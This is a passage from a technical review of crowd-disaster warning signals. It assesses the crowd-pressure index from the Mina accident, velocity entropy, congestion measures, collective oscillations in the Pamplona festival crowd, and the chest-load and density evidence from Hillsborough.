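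Measurement errors also matter at this scale. A one-pixel (4 cm) error in a head's position between two frames of the Mina video changes the person's apparent velocity by 32 cm/s. If every head had an independent error of this size, smoothing with R = 1 m at eight people per square metre would reduce the error in V to about 4.5 cm/s, almost as large as the whole spread at the threshold. Measuring velocities over a full second would reduce the error to about 0.6 cm/s but would hide brief jolts.

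### How much warning it gave

The index passed 0.02/s² about ten minutes before the accident, whereas the average flow had dropped below 0.8 people per metre per second more than 30 minutes before it. Ten minutes is long enough to stop people joining the back of a crowd but may not be enough to clear a packed one. Johansson and colleagues advise acting no later than when stop-and-go waves appear. By that standard, an alarm at 0.02/s² would have come more than 20 minutes late.

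The same paper compares how well the index and other measures locate the danger. Besides density, the team mapped the divergence of the velocity field, which shows where people are moving closer together, and its curl, which shows where the movement rotates. Neither indicated where or when the accident would start. The index was highest in the area where people first fell.

This result is weaker evidence for early warning than it seems, because the map averages the period from 11:45 to 12:30 and the accident started at about 12:28. Movement caused by the accident therefore adds to the variance at each point, as does the crowd's gradual slowdown. A control room at 12:20 would have had less data. The index was high where people fell, but the map does not show that it would have identified the place beforehand.

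The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the outcome. Their only comparison is with video from the same place in 2005, when the index did not reach such high values and no accident happened. One disaster and one safe year cannot show how often the index would pass 0.02/s² in a crowd that later disperses safely.

The safe pilgrimage a year later does not show that the index works either. Physics World reports that the Saudi authorities adopted recommendations from the study, including automated video monitoring. But Helbing and colleagues describe a system that counted pilgrims, and they list many other changes made at the same time. The authorities enlarged the stoning pillars, made the streets one-way, gave groups fixed times and routes, and removed people camping in the streets. Any of these changes could have prevented a crush, and most years pass without one.

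Johansson and colleagues are more cautious about automation than many papers that cite them. They say that both thresholds depend on R, may depend on the kind of crowd, and need calibrating. They recommend that staff watch speeded-up video with the index overlaid, instead of relying on an automated alarm. Stop-and-go waves and turbulence are easy to see in speeded-up video.

The 2010 Love Parade could provide a second case, but researchers disagree about whether crowd turbulence made people fall there. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* concludes from a qualitative analysis of public videos that turbulence made people stumble and pile up. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling crowd pressure and turbulence through a mixed-type continuum approach*, state that turbulence did not cause anyone to fall, although they too saw chaotic movement in the video. They do not explain the basis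 for their claim, which fits poorly with the sideways waves that Sieben and Seyfried's witnesses described. Neither paper calculates the crowd-pressure index from the footage, so the disaster is not yet evidence for or against the threshold.

Tests of other movement signals can be just as small. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) describes a flow-based alarm for drone video that was tested on two dangerous episodes. It went off 4.4 seconds before one and missed the other.

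### High values in harmless crowds

Because the index is a product, a loose crowd with varied movement can have the same value as a packed crowd with very little.

| People per m² | Spread of velocities that gives 0.02/s² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cm/s |
| 2 | 10 cm/s |
| 4 | 7 cm/s |
| 8 | 5 cm/s |
| 10 | 4.5 cm/s |

Walking speeds vary by more than this among people who can walk freely. Johansson and colleagues use a standard deviation of 26 cm/s for preferred walking speeds in one of their simulations. With one person per square metre and no smoothing, that variation alone gives an index of 0.07/s², more than three times the threshold, even when everyone is walking comfortably in the same direction.

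Two-way traffic is worse. Suppose people walk at 1 m/s on a wide pavement, half in each direction, at a density of one person per square metre. The average velocity is zero and everyone differs from it by 1 m/s, so the index for the whole pavement is 1/s², or 50 times the threshold. Smoothing over one metre would barely change this if each direction kept to its own side.

The problem did not arise at Mina because the crowd was dense and nearly everyone was heading for the same entrance. A system for ordinary streets needs a density condition, such as calculating the index only where local density exceeds five people per square metre. The alarm then also depends on a density threshold, which brings in the difficulties of body size and smoothing radius. Comparing the velocity at each point with its recent average there would also help with two-way traffic, because velocity in a steady lane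 varies little over time.

### Movement without force, and force without movement

The name "crowd pressure" comes from the physics of gases, where pressure depends on the density of the molecules and the variance of their velocities. Gas molecules exert pressure by colliding, but people in a packed crowd lean on each other all the time and can exert large forces while hardly moving.

Multiplying the index by a body mass of 65 kg gives a force per metre of width. An index of 0.02/s² gives about 1.3 newtons per metre, while Liang and colleagues cite estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 newtons per metre for the pressure in crowd disasters. The movement that the index measures therefore accounts for roughly a thousandth of the force. If the index is useful, it is because that movement is a symptom of large contact forces that change quickly.

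Helbing and colleagues claim only, in a footnote, that the index is likely to rise with mechanical pressure, at least after averaging over short fluctuations in force. They had no force measurements from Mina to check this. A later review, *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (Helbing and Johansson, 2013), defines crowd turbulence as irregular motion caused by "strong and rapidly changing forces", so strong but constant forces would not produce it.

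The crowd-pressure index misses the danger to people pinned in place, as spectators were at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989. If nobody can move, the velocity variance is zero and so is the index, however dense the crowd is and however hard people are pressed together. The index could also fall as the situation gets worse. If every velocity halves as a crowd packs together, the variance drops to a quarter, so the index falls unless the density at least quadruples.

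The same limit appears in computer models. In *Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations* (2007), Yu and Johansson, who also worked on the Mina study, simulated people who push harder for space as the crowd gets denser. The index stayed low while density rose, then jumped as turbulence began. Yu and Johansson note that there is no turbulence if everyone stops. In the simulation, strong interactions kept people from stopping, and at Mina the average speed never fell to zero, so neither the simulation nor the Mina study shows how to recognise a crush in a crowd that stands still.

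### An independent test at a narrow door

The best test outside the Mina team took place in a gym at the University of Navarra in Spain. Garcimartín, Pastor and colleagues (2017), in *Pedestrian collective motion in competitive room evacuation*, asked 95 volunteers aged about 22 to leave through a 69 cm wide door 33 times. In ten drills the volunteers had to avoid deliberate contact, in ten they could touch each other softly, and in 13 they could push moderately.

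The volunteers wore red hats so that software could track them from a camera above the door. The researchers fitted a strip of 128 pressure sensors to one side of the door frame and counted how often any of them registered more than 3 kg/cm². The strip broke in the 27th drill, so they had only six pressure readings for the drills with pushing.

The researchers focused on an 80 by 80 cm square in front of the door, where density was close to eight people per square metre early in the drills. Density there was lower in the drills without deliberate contact, but neither density (p = 0.1) nor speed towards the door (p = 0.06) differed significantly between soft contact and moderate pushing. The crowd-pressure index, which the researchers call kinetic stress, differed clearly between all three kinds of drill (p < 0.00001). When people pushed, there were sudden collective movements in directions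 away from the exit, and many people moved backwards.

This supports the claim that the index carries information that density does not. It also gives some support to the conjecture about mechanical pressure, because both the index and the sensor readings rose from one set of rules to the next. However, a comparison of three groups of drills does not show that the index follows force from one second to the next, or that a given value of the index corresponds to a given force. Garcimartín and colleagues suggest contact stress as an alternative to the index.

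The threshold performed much worse. The index was well above 0.02/s² under all three sets of rules, including the one without deliberate contact, so an alarm set to the Mina value would have sounded in every type of drill. Garcimartín and colleagues attribute the high values to the difference between a narrow door and a wide approach.

Their calculation would also be hard to repeat in a control room. They compared the velocity at each spot with the average over all drills of the same type at the same stage of the evacuation. An operator sees each crowd only once, so has to average over time or space instead, which can give a different value.

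### Velocity entropy

Velocity entropy measures how evenly movement is spread over different directions or speeds. Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Congestion detection of pedestrians using the velocity entropy* (2015) as a way to detect congestion without tracking individuals. Their software estimates movement from changes in the picture, which is useful where heads overlap too much to follow.

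Liang and colleagues use separate values for direction and speed. For direction, the software sorts the moving points in the picture into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. With pⱼ as the share of points in bin j, the direction entropy is

E = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

If every point moves in the same direction, E is 0. If half move one way and half the other, it is 1, and if they are spread evenly over all 36 bins, it reaches its maximum of about 5.2. The formula for speed is the same, with ten bins between 0 and 0.1 m/s. That range suits a crowd that has almost stopped, but at Mina people still moved at about 0.3 m/s at an average density of six per square metre, so most of their speeds would have been above it.

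Huang and colleagues checked the method on simulated crowds and on video of the Love Parade, where it detected abnormal crowd behaviour in real time. Liang and colleagues used velocity entropy to check a simulation of the same disaster against video of a three-metre square around a pole that people were trying to climb. During ten seconds of turbulent movement, the direction entropy ranged from 1.23 to 3.93. Swings that large would repeatedly switch a fixed-threshold alarm on and off. Liang and colleagues think that people shaking their heads added to the fluctuations.

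Direction entropy works better than the crowd-pressure index for two-way traffic. But it ignores density, so people strolling in all directions across a station hall can produce the maximum value. It also ignores speed, so slight swaying counts as much as violent jolts.

### Congestion Level and Congestion Number

Another approach is to look for places where people cannot move past each other smoothly. Feliciani and Nishinari, in *Investigation of pedestrian evacuation scenarios through congestion level and crowd danger*, divide the floor into 20 cm cells and average the velocities in each cell over 2.5 seconds. From these they calculate the vorticity ω, which describes how strongly the movement rotates around a cell. The Congestion Level compares the highest and lowest vorticity within a roughly circular region 1.4 m across:

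CL = (ω_max − ω_min) / v̄

Here v̄ is the average speed in the region. Taking the difference keeps orderly rotation, such as a couple dancing, from automatically counting as congestion. The Congestion Level has units of 1/m. Multiplying it by density gives a second measure, called crowd danger, in 1/m³.

They calibrated both measures on laboratory experiments with one-way, two-way and disordered movement. In disordered crowds, the maximum Congestion Level stopped rising at about 15 per metre as density increased. They speculate that accidents become more likely when crowd danger exceeds 75 per cubic metre. At a Congestion Level of 15, that threshold corresponds to five people per square metre, so for the most disordered crowds it is close to an ordinary density limit.

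The paper then applies the measures to three sets of evacuation or entry experiments. With up to 50 children leaving a room, the map of crowd danger looked much like the map of density. With 273 people pushing towards a mock concert entrance, density was high almost everywhere, while crowd danger had two peaks, one of them far from the entrance. The paper says these results matched its authors' impression of the video. Nobody independently recorded where people came close to falling, so the experiment cannot show whether the peaks marked the dangerous places.

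Zanlungo, Feliciani and colleagues (2020), in *Some considerations on crowd Congestion Level*, turned the measure into a pure number. Their reference point is a disc about the size of a person, with radius R = 0.2 m, that turns like a wheel. If its average speed is v̄, its vorticity is 3v̄/R. Two such discs turning in opposite directions differ by 6v̄/R. Dividing the measured difference by this reference gives the Congestion Number:

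CN = CL × R/6

With R = 0.2 m, this is the Congestion Level divided by 30 metres⁻¹, so the laboratory plateau of 15 becomes 0.5. Values near 1 indicate extreme congestion, but higher values are possible.

Both measures stay the same if every velocity in the crowd changes by the same factor, unlike the crowd-pressure index, which falls when the whole crowd slows down. But both measures divide by the average speed, so small tracking errors can produce large values in a crowd that has almost stopped, which would make the measures unreliable for people pinned in place.

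The three measures respond very differently to the same simple crowds. The values below assume perfect tracking and no smoothing. In the first three rows, the density is one person per square metre and everyone walks at 1 m/s.

| Crowd | Crowd-pressure index for the whole area | Direction entropy | Congestion Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone walks the same way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two orderly lanes in opposite directions | 1/s² | 1 | 5 per metre where the lanes meet, 0 elsewhere |
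| People walk in random directions | 1/s² | Up to 5.2 | High in many places |
| Packed people cannot move | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Zanlungo and colleagues tested the Congestion Number on simulations of two streams of people crossing at right angles. In one version, the computer planned everyone's movements in advance so that nobody had to slow down. In another, people had realistic bodies and had to avoid each other. Density peaked at almost nine people per square metre in both, but the highest Congestion Number was about 0.26 in the planned crowd and 1.26 in the realistic one. The measure therefore separated orderly from disordered movement at the same density. In an experiment with 54 volunteers, density peaked at only 2.7 people per square metre, and the Congestion Number reached 0.51.

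These tests show that the number detects disorder, which is not the same as danger. The paper explicitly does not try to justify the measure's relevance to crowd safety and refers readers to the original work on the Congestion Level. Feliciani and Nishinari's account of that work relies on laboratory crowds, and they only "speculate" about the one danger value they propose.

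## Collective oscillations in dense crowds

Collective oscillation, in which hundreds of packed people slowly circle together, is more orderly than the movement that velocity variance and the Congestion Level are meant to detect. *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a festival crowd in Pamplona, Spain, and proposes it as a warning sign. Software can detect it without finding or following individual people. However, the Pamplona crowd oscillated in all four years the researchers filmed it and dispersed safely each time.

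### Four years of video from one square

The San Fermín festival opens at noon on 6 July with a ceremony called the Chupinazo. More than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. The crowd builds slowly, in the same place and at the same time each year, so researchers can repeat their measurements without packing thousands of volunteers together. The team filmed the crowd from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

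The team measured density with a neural network that finds heads. Other researchers had trained it on 300 pictures of dense crowds, and the team trained it further on four hand-labelled images from the square. Its counts differed from manual counts by less than 5%. In the last hour before the ceremony, the average density rose steadily from about two to nearly six people per square metre, with local peaks of nine.

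The crowd's movement stayed weak until about half an hour before noon, when the average density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. Velocity fluctuations then began to grow, with sudden bursts. Patches of fast movement were only a few metres across, but groups moving in the same direction extended over more than ten metres. In *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, Gu and Guiselin estimate that such a group contains about 500 people and has a mass of several dozen tonnes.

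People followed roughly circular paths and returned close to their starting points about every 18 seconds. Each person circled their own spot, unlike fans at heavy-metal concerts, who sometimes run around a common centre. Clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common. No music or other signal set the rhythm, and the team saw no sign of deliberate pushing once the crowd was dense, although people who could not get in kept pressing inwards at the entrances.

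### Detecting a rhythm without tracking anyone

The method begins with particle image velocimetry, a standard way to measure fluid flow. The software divides the picture into windows about 1.5 metres wide and compares each window with the same part of the scene about half a second later. It finds the shift that best matches the two images and divides it by the time between them to get the local velocity. The software needs only a visible pattern that moves, so it does not have to recognise heads.

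This produces a record of velocity over time at each spot. A Fourier transform then splits each record into oscillations of different frequencies, much as one could split a piano chord into notes. The result is a velocity spectrum:

S(ω) = ⟨|v(r, ω)|²⟩

Here v(r, ω) is the part of the velocity at position r that oscillates with angular frequency ω, and the brackets mean an average over all positions. The software squares the values before averaging because groups moving in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

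Below about four people per square metre, the spectrum was highest at zero frequency, which means the crowd had no regular rhythm. Above that density, the spectrum peaked at ω₀ = 0.35 ± 0.05 radians per second. The period is 2π/ω₀, or 18 seconds (range about 16 to 21).

To tell circling from swaying, the team calculated separate spectra for direction and speed. Someone who sways back and forth stops at each end, so their speed rises and falls regularly. Moving in a circle changes a person's direction but can leave their speed constant. In Pamplona, the direction spectrum had a peak at the 18-second period, but the speed spectrum did not. The paths of individual people in the 2023 video confirmed that they were circling.

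A spectrum must cover several cycles to distinguish a rhythm from chance movements. The team followed the onset of the oscillations in three-minute stretches of video, each long enough for ten cycles. An alarm based on the same analysis would therefore respond more slowly than one based on a single density reading.

### Why the period grows with the width

After the opening, security staff and musicians moved through the square and split the crowd in two. The whole crowd had been 23.1 metres across at its narrowest. The two parts were 10.0 and 9.1 metres across, and both oscillated faster than the whole crowd had. When the team multiplied each frequency by the corresponding width, the peaks in the spectra lined up. The period is therefore roughly proportional to the width, at about 0.8 seconds per metre.

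Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that treats the crowd as a single mass held by a spring, which represents the walls and the compressed bodies between them. In a narrow space, few people stand between the middle of the crowd and the wall, so a small displacement compresses them strongly and the crowd returns quickly. In a wide space, more people share the compression, so the spring is softer and the crowd returns more slowly.

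A spring alone would only make the crowd sway until friction stopped it. The model therefore adds a force p, which represents people pushing against the ground with their feet. With u as the crowd's displacement and v as its velocity, the equations are

∂v/∂t = −γv + p − ku

∂p/∂t = −γₚp + γₚβv − α²(p × v) × p

In the first equation, γ is the drag strength and k is the spring stiffness. In the second, γₚ determines how quickly the pushing force fades, and β determines how strongly people step in the direction the crowd is already carrying them. The last term turns the pushing force away from the direction of movement. Because the velocity follows the force while the force keeps turning away from it, the crowd moves in a circle.

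In the team's model, which neglects inertia, oscillation begins when β exceeds γ + k/γₚ, with an initial angular frequency of √(kγₚ/γ). In a simple elastic material between two walls, k is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so doubling the width would halve the frequency.

The equations do not contain density, so they cannot explain why the oscillation starts at four people per square metre. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) adds that the physical origin of the turning term is still unclear. The evidence for the effect of width is also limited, because all the crowds compared, apart from the full square, were between 9 and 11 metres across. Extending the rule to much larger venues would be risky, but if it held for a space 100 metres wide, one cycle would take about 78 seconds and ten cycles about 13 minutes.

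### The Love Parade video

The team ran the same analysis on two clips of surveillance video from the 2010 Love Parade. Again, the direction of movement oscillated and the speed did not. They estimated a density of 8 ± 1 people per square metre from one frame, using people's shoulders for scale. In 2013, Ma, Song and colleagues had already reported periodic movement in the Love Parade crowd, but they described it as swaying along a line.

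Gu and colleagues conclude from this that crowd quakes, another name for crowd turbulence, "are not turbulent but periodic". This matters for an automated system because a regular rhythm appears as a peak in a spectrum, but there may be no peak if people are thrown about irregularly.

The conclusion is broader than the evidence. The clips last 102 and 25 seconds. If the rule about width holds, one cycle took about nine seconds, so the shorter clip covers only about three cycles. The team chose these clips because large movements were already visible, so they show that a crowd close to disaster oscillated, but not when the oscillation began. The team could not correct the picture for perspective. It also used the extent of the oscillating region as the width, rather than the distance between walls, which makes the Love Parade a weaker test of the spring model.

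The clips also do not show that the movement at Mina was periodic. The pilgrims were walking towards a bridge, whereas the crowds in both of the team's examples were mostly standing. Even in Pamplona, the direction of movement changed rhythmically but the speed fluctuated irregularly.

Oscillation could still have contributed to the deaths in Duisburg. A crowd that changes direction every few seconds could produce the sideways waves that witnesses described to police, according to Sieben and Seyfried. However, nobody has matched the oscillation in the video to particular falls.

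### The referees' doubts

According to the *Peer Review File* that Nature published, the first version of the paper covered only three years in Pamplona, before the opening. One anonymous referee objected that all the conclusions came from a single setting and asked whether they would hold elsewhere, for example at a stadium concert. The team then added the 2024 video, the split crowd and the Love Parade. These additions satisfied the other two referees, who recommended publication.

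The first referee still praised the data but found the theory unconvincing. The referee suggested that new arrivals might set off a chain of small movements as people made room, and that the wish to stay near friends might make these movements circular. Another referee had also suspected that the inflow from the side streets was driving the motion. The team replied that arrivals could set the period only if they came in regular pulses, which would make the crowd's speed oscillate too. This is a good argument against arrivals setting the rhythm, but steady pushing at the entrances could still supply some of the energy.

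The most important counterexample is a 2013 experiment, mentioned by one referee, in which up to 600 people stood in an area of 10 by 10 metres without oscillating. The density reached up to six people per square metre, about the same as in Pamplona at noon, and the area was as wide as one of the two parts of the Pamplona crowd that oscillated. Density and width are therefore not enough to predict oscillation.

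The team agreed that "dense crowds do not have to oscillate" and compared the experiment to a moment in its own video, just before the festival opens, when everyone in the square stops moving and raises a red handkerchief. The team also acknowledged that it could not determine from its data or theory whether a crowd has to reach a minimum size before it oscillates.

| Crowd | People per m² | Width | Period |
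|---|---|---|---|
| Pamplona, before the opening | 4 to 6 | 23.1 m | 18 s |
| Pamplona, split crowd | Packed | 10.0 m and 9.1 m | About 8 s and 7 s* |
| Love Parade | 8 ± 1 | 11 m | About 9 s* |
| 2013 experiment | Up to 6 | 10 m | No oscillation |

*Calculated from the width and the 18-second period of the full square.

An alarm set at four people per square metre would have sounded in all of these crowds, but one based on the spectrum would not have sounded in the experiment. Measures based on positions may miss this difference. The team notes, for example, that Cordes and colleagues' scheme, which uses the Intrusion number, would group the Pamplona crowd with crowds that wait quietly.

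### An alarm that would sound every year

Gu and colleagues propose that software monitor the frequency of the peak in real time. They argue that the onset of oscillations is sharp and visible in the spectrum while people are still moving less than a body's width. In Physics World's *Modelling the motion of confined crowds could help prevent crushing incidents* (2025), Guiselin suggests that staff try to evacuate the space as soon as oscillations appear.

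This rule would have required evacuating the square in Pamplona in all four years. Yet according to Physics Today, the ceremony has taken place for more than a century without any reported serious injuries. Denis Bartolo, who led the study, recalls people who had been in the square telling him that the pressure on their chests became painful (Kugel, *The physics that keeps a crowd from becoming a stampede*). The onset of oscillation therefore identifies a crowd that can move people against their will, but most such crowds may never have a disaster.

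Oscillations alone do not explain why the Pamplona crowd stayed safe and the Love Parade crowd in Duisburg did not. Physics Today points to the side streets around the Pamplona square, which let people escape when pressure builds near the walls, while the Love Parade crowd was in a narrow entrance with few ways out. Gu and Guiselin suggest that Pamplona is safer because the event is short and people choose to attend, knowing something of the risks. The Love Parade crowd was also denser. A spectrum does not show where the exits are or how long people have been standing, so an operator would need to get this information elsewhere.

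The lead time is also uncertain. In Yale Scientific's *Ordered Chaos*, Gu says the method might help prevent an accident up to 20 minutes in advance. In Pamplona, oscillations began about 30 minutes before the opening, but no accident followed, so the lead time could not be measured. The Love Parade clips are too short for measuring it.

A spectral alarm would also have lost its signal in the handkerchief moment, when everyone stopped moving although the crowd was near its maximum density. The same would happen if people were pinned in place. But the pause supports Bartolo's suggestion in Kugel's article that organisers could ask an oscillating crowd to stand still. People in Pamplona did so within seconds, though they knew the ritual and wanted to take part. Standing still also leaves people as tightly packed as before.

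Annalisa Quaini, a mathematician who was not involved in the study, told Kugel that grainy security footage at night may not show the circular motion. The team told Physics World in 2025 that it wanted to test the theory at other events, but no field trial of the alarm appears to have been published since.

### Calculation: the crowd-pressure index in Pamplona

The Pamplona study does not calculate the crowd-pressure index (density times velocity variance), but its figures allow a rough comparison with the threshold of 0.02/s² from Mina. Someone who circles once every 18 seconds at a radius of r metres moves at 0.35 × r metres per second. At four people per square metre, the index reaches 0.02/s² when people move at about 7 cm/s, the speed of someone circling at a radius of only 20 cm. The index could therefore pass the Mina threshold soon after the oscillation begins.

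By noon, the density was close to six people per square metre. If people moved in circles one metre across, their speed would be about 17 cm/s and the mean squared velocity about 0.03 m²/s², in the middle of the paper's 0 to 0.06 m²/s² scale for velocity fluctuations. The index would be 6 × 0.03 = 0.18/s², or nine times the threshold.

The two studies average velocities over different areas, about 2.25 m² in Pamplona and the equivalent of about 6.3 m² at Mina. If neighbours moved independently, the smaller area would make the variance about 2.8 times as large. Correcting for this would reduce the Pamplona index to 0.065/s², still three times the threshold. The actual correction should be much smaller because neighbours in Pamplona mostly moved together.

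Measurement error makes the exact time of crossing uncertain. In 2023 and 2024, the error was about 5 cm/s in each of the two velocity components. If these errors were random, they would add 0.005 m²/s² to the variance. At four people per square metre, that would give a motionless crowd an index of 0.02/s².

Even so, the index was very probably far above the threshold shortly before noon. The Pamplona crowd is the harmless case that the Mina study largely lacked, and it suggests that a threshold of 0.02/s² does not separate dangerous crowds from safe ones.

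The index could also fail in the opposite direction. If a camera covers only a few metres, everyone in view may belong to the same moving group, and subtracting the average velocity would remove most of their movement. The index would then be close to zero even though hundreds of people were moving together. A velocity spectrum avoids this because it measures how velocity changes over time.

### A model of legs and bodies

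The spring model describes the crowd as a whole, not the individuals in it. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues, 2026) models individuals, starting from how people keep their balance. Each simulated person has an upper body and a pair of legs, and the upper body can move horizontally relative to the legs. When the upper body leans away from the feet, gravity pulls it further over, and the legs move back underneath it. Different people's upper bodies repel each other, as do their legs.

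With v as the velocity of a person's upper body, w as that of the legs, and e as the direction from the legs to the body, the model is

dv/dt = λᵤ(se − v) − λv − repulsion from other bodies

dw/dt = λ_b(se − w) − repulsion from other legs

The rate λᵤ sets how quickly the body tips, λ_b sets how quickly the legs respond, and λ sets how strongly the body resists being moved. The speed s is the same for tipping and recovery.

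In one simulation, 196 people stood in a 7-by-7-metre square, four per square metre. The body tipped at a rate of 1 per second, the legs responded at half that rate, and s was 0.2 m/s. The whole crowd soon began to circle, about once every 12 seconds. When the legs responded faster than the body tipped and s was 1 m/s, waves travelled diagonally through the crowd instead.

The simulated square has no walls, and anyone who leaves on one side reappears on the other. In the spring model, removing the walls makes k zero and the rhythm disappears, but the new model suggests that a crowd might circle without confinement. The simulated period is more than twice what the rule from Pamplona would give for a width of seven metres, though the comparison is loose because that rule describes crowds with real boundaries.

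If the balance model is right, collective oscillation is more closely connected to falls than density is, because it appears when people tip faster than their feet can catch up. But Chatagnon and colleagues chose those rates to explore the model and did not measure them in real people. They say the model still needs calibration against experiments and video. It also has no rule for falling, so a simulated person can lean and stagger but never fall.

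## Contact forces, breathing and falls

Contact force and loss of balance are more directly related to injury than density, velocity variance or oscillation, but they are harder to measure. The force on one person's chest can come from people several metres away, and it may not be visible in an overhead image.

### How force builds up between bodies

When people lean on somebody, they transfer part of their weight. Keith Still's web page *Pressure modelling/analysis* collects tests in which volunteers leaned on guardrails or pushed them. In a US study, three people exerted 792 newtons (N) by leaning, about the weight of an 80 kg adult, and 609 N by pushing. In an Australian study, three people who leaned and pushed together reached 1,370 N, and five people simulating a panic reached 3,430 N. The force per person ranged from about 200 N to nearly 700 N.

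In a line of people, each person adds some force to what arrives from behind and absorbs some of it through their feet. Suppose everyone adds a force f and passes on a share r of the force they receive. With n people behind, the person at the front then feels

F = f × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If ten people in a line each add 200 N and pass on all the force they receive, the force at the front is 2,000 N. It falls to about 890 N if each person absorbs a fifth of the force they receive, and to about 400 N if each absorbs half. The density can be the same in all three cases.

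This also helps explain why neighbours in an evenly packed crowd can feel very different forces. They may differ in how deep the crowd is behind them, whether a barrier shields them, and whether they face forward and take the load on the chest or have turned and take it on the shoulder. In packed grains such as sand, the load runs along branching chains of contacts, so a heavily loaded grain can lie next to one that carries almost nothing. Packed bodies probably behave similarly, although they are softer and people shift to relieve the pressure. There is little direct evidence from crowds. In their review, Chatagnon and colleagues call for new techniques to measure the strength and location of contacts in dense crowds and how they change over time.

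### Chest load and time

The breathing muscles can expand the chest against a moderate load for a while, but breaths become shallower and the muscles tire. A load that is bearable for ten seconds can therefore kill within minutes. A much heavier load stops the chest from expanding at all.

*Pressure modelling/analysis* gives the following forces, which come from very different kinds of evidence.

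| Force | What it describes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 623 N | Typical limit for men pressed against a flat bar 10 cm wide | Volunteers' discomfort or anxiety |
| 800 N | The same, when they could push back | Volunteers' discomfort or anxiety |
| 1,112 N | Death after four to six minutes | Estimate |
| 2,550 ± 250 N | Steady load that causes flail chest in a man | Rib-cage model |
| 3,600–4,000 N | Chest load under a pile of people 3 m high | Fruin's calculation for the Ibrox Park stadium disaster |
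| 4,050 ± 320 N | Sudden load that causes flail chest in a man | Rib-cage model |
| Over 4,500 N | Load on steel railings in several fatal incidents | Inferred from bent metal |
| 6,227 N | Death after 15 seconds | Estimate |

In flail chest, several ribs are broken and part of the chest wall moves separately from the rest. The model's figures are too high to serve as a safety limit, because people can suffocate without broken ribs, as the three men described by Voucharas and colleagues did. The force on the railing can't be treated as the load on one person's chest, since several people may have shared it.

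The volunteer tests are more reliable evidence, but they measured the load at which people wanted to stop, not the load at which they could no longer breathe. Women tolerated significantly less than men. Liang and colleagues' figure of 1,000 to 2,000 N per metre for crowd disasters corresponds to 500 to 1,000 N on a person half a metre wide. This range includes both volunteer limits, so a load that is only unpleasant at first may be dangerous if it lasts.

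The two estimates of fatal loads suggest that force and time do not simply multiply. If they did, the figure of 6,227 N for 15 seconds would imply death at 1,112 N after 84 seconds, not four to six minutes. An alarm that added up force over time would therefore misjudge at least one of these cases. Wang, Shen and Weng (2023), in *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd*, use a more flexible formula for crushing risk:

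R = A × [ln(f + U)]^η × [ln(D + V)]^μ − B × f − W

Here f is the average load on a person, D is how long it lasts, and the other letters are constants. The formula comes from experiments, which cannot expose volunteers to fatal loads, so using it to predict deaths means extrapolating.

### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989, a crush at a football match at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield, England, led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters, according to *From the Hillsborough disaster to the new investigations* by the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales. The supporters stood on a terrace that fences divided into pens, with another high fence between them and the pitch. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* describes how people in the central pens collapsed underfoot. Near the front of pen 3, a crush barrier broke and people fell into a pile. Cameras were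 sending pictures of the distress to the control room.

*Hillsborough Taylor Interim Report 1989* (Taylor, 1989), the first report of the public inquiry, has separate chapters on the lack of fixed capacities for the pens and the lack of effective monitoring. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, did the technical work for the inquiry. *The Hillsborough Incident 15 April 1989* (Nicholson, 1989) describes how HSE staff marked every visible head on police photographs taken at 3:03 p.m., shortly after kick-off. They then used pictures of the empty pens from the same camera position to work out where people had stood.

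| Part of pen 3 | Area | People | People per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back wall to third barrier | 35.9 m² | 268 | 7.5 |
| Third to second barrier | 50.2 m² | 382 | 7.6 |
| Second to first barrier | 50.2 m² | 409 | 8.1 |
| First barrier to front fence | 51.7 m² | 517* | 10.0* |
| Whole pen | 188.0 m² | 1,576 | 8.4 |

*Assumed, because heads near the front were hard to make out.

The photographs covered only about three quarters of the pen, so the investigators assumed a similar density in the rest. They based the figure for the front on packing tests in their laboratory and a measurement from another photograph. Even with these uncertainties, the density in the pen was far above the 5.4 people per square metre that the national safety guide allowed for a terrace in good condition. The area they measured in pen 2 had 5.0 people per square metre.

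A second technical note, HSE's *Hillsborough Inquiry*, estimated from video that density rose from about six people per square metre at the back of the terrace to ten or eleven at the front. People in the middle, where density was about eight, did not appear unduly worried. Many density alarms would have treated the middle as an emergency too, although the worst of the crush was further forward.

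The broken barrier, number 124A, helps explain the difference. Nicholson estimated that it was about 60 years old. Rust had thinned its tube from a nominal 4.5 mm to 0.4 mm in one place and eaten through it in another. Cutlack, an expert witness, later concluded that the load had also exceeded the barrier's design load. IOPC's *Changes to the barrier layout* lists his three reasons: the density of the crowd, its depth behind the barrier, and another barrier further up that was much too low. HSE had noted in 1989 that people can bend over a low barrier and pass the force on to those in front. A density map would show only the first of Cutlack's three reasons.

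A barrier can hold even when the people pressed against it cannot breathe. The HSE note mentions a test load of 6,000 N per metre for terrace barriers. Spread evenly, that load would put 3,000 N on a person half a metre wide, almost five times what male volunteers would tolerate.

Pathologists attributed nearly all the deaths to compression asphyxia. The Liverpool Echo reported that at the later inquests they used this one term for various mechanisms, so the recorded cause does not show who suffocated standing and who died under other people. Not everyone died at once. The original inquests had not considered evidence about events after 3:15 p.m., a limit that the new inquests heard was "wholly wrong", according to the newspaper. It also reported pathologists' evidence that one 18-year-old may have survived for more than an hour after the crush. An alarm after the first collapse could therefore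 still have saved lives if rescuers had acted on it.

#### What a motion-based index would have read

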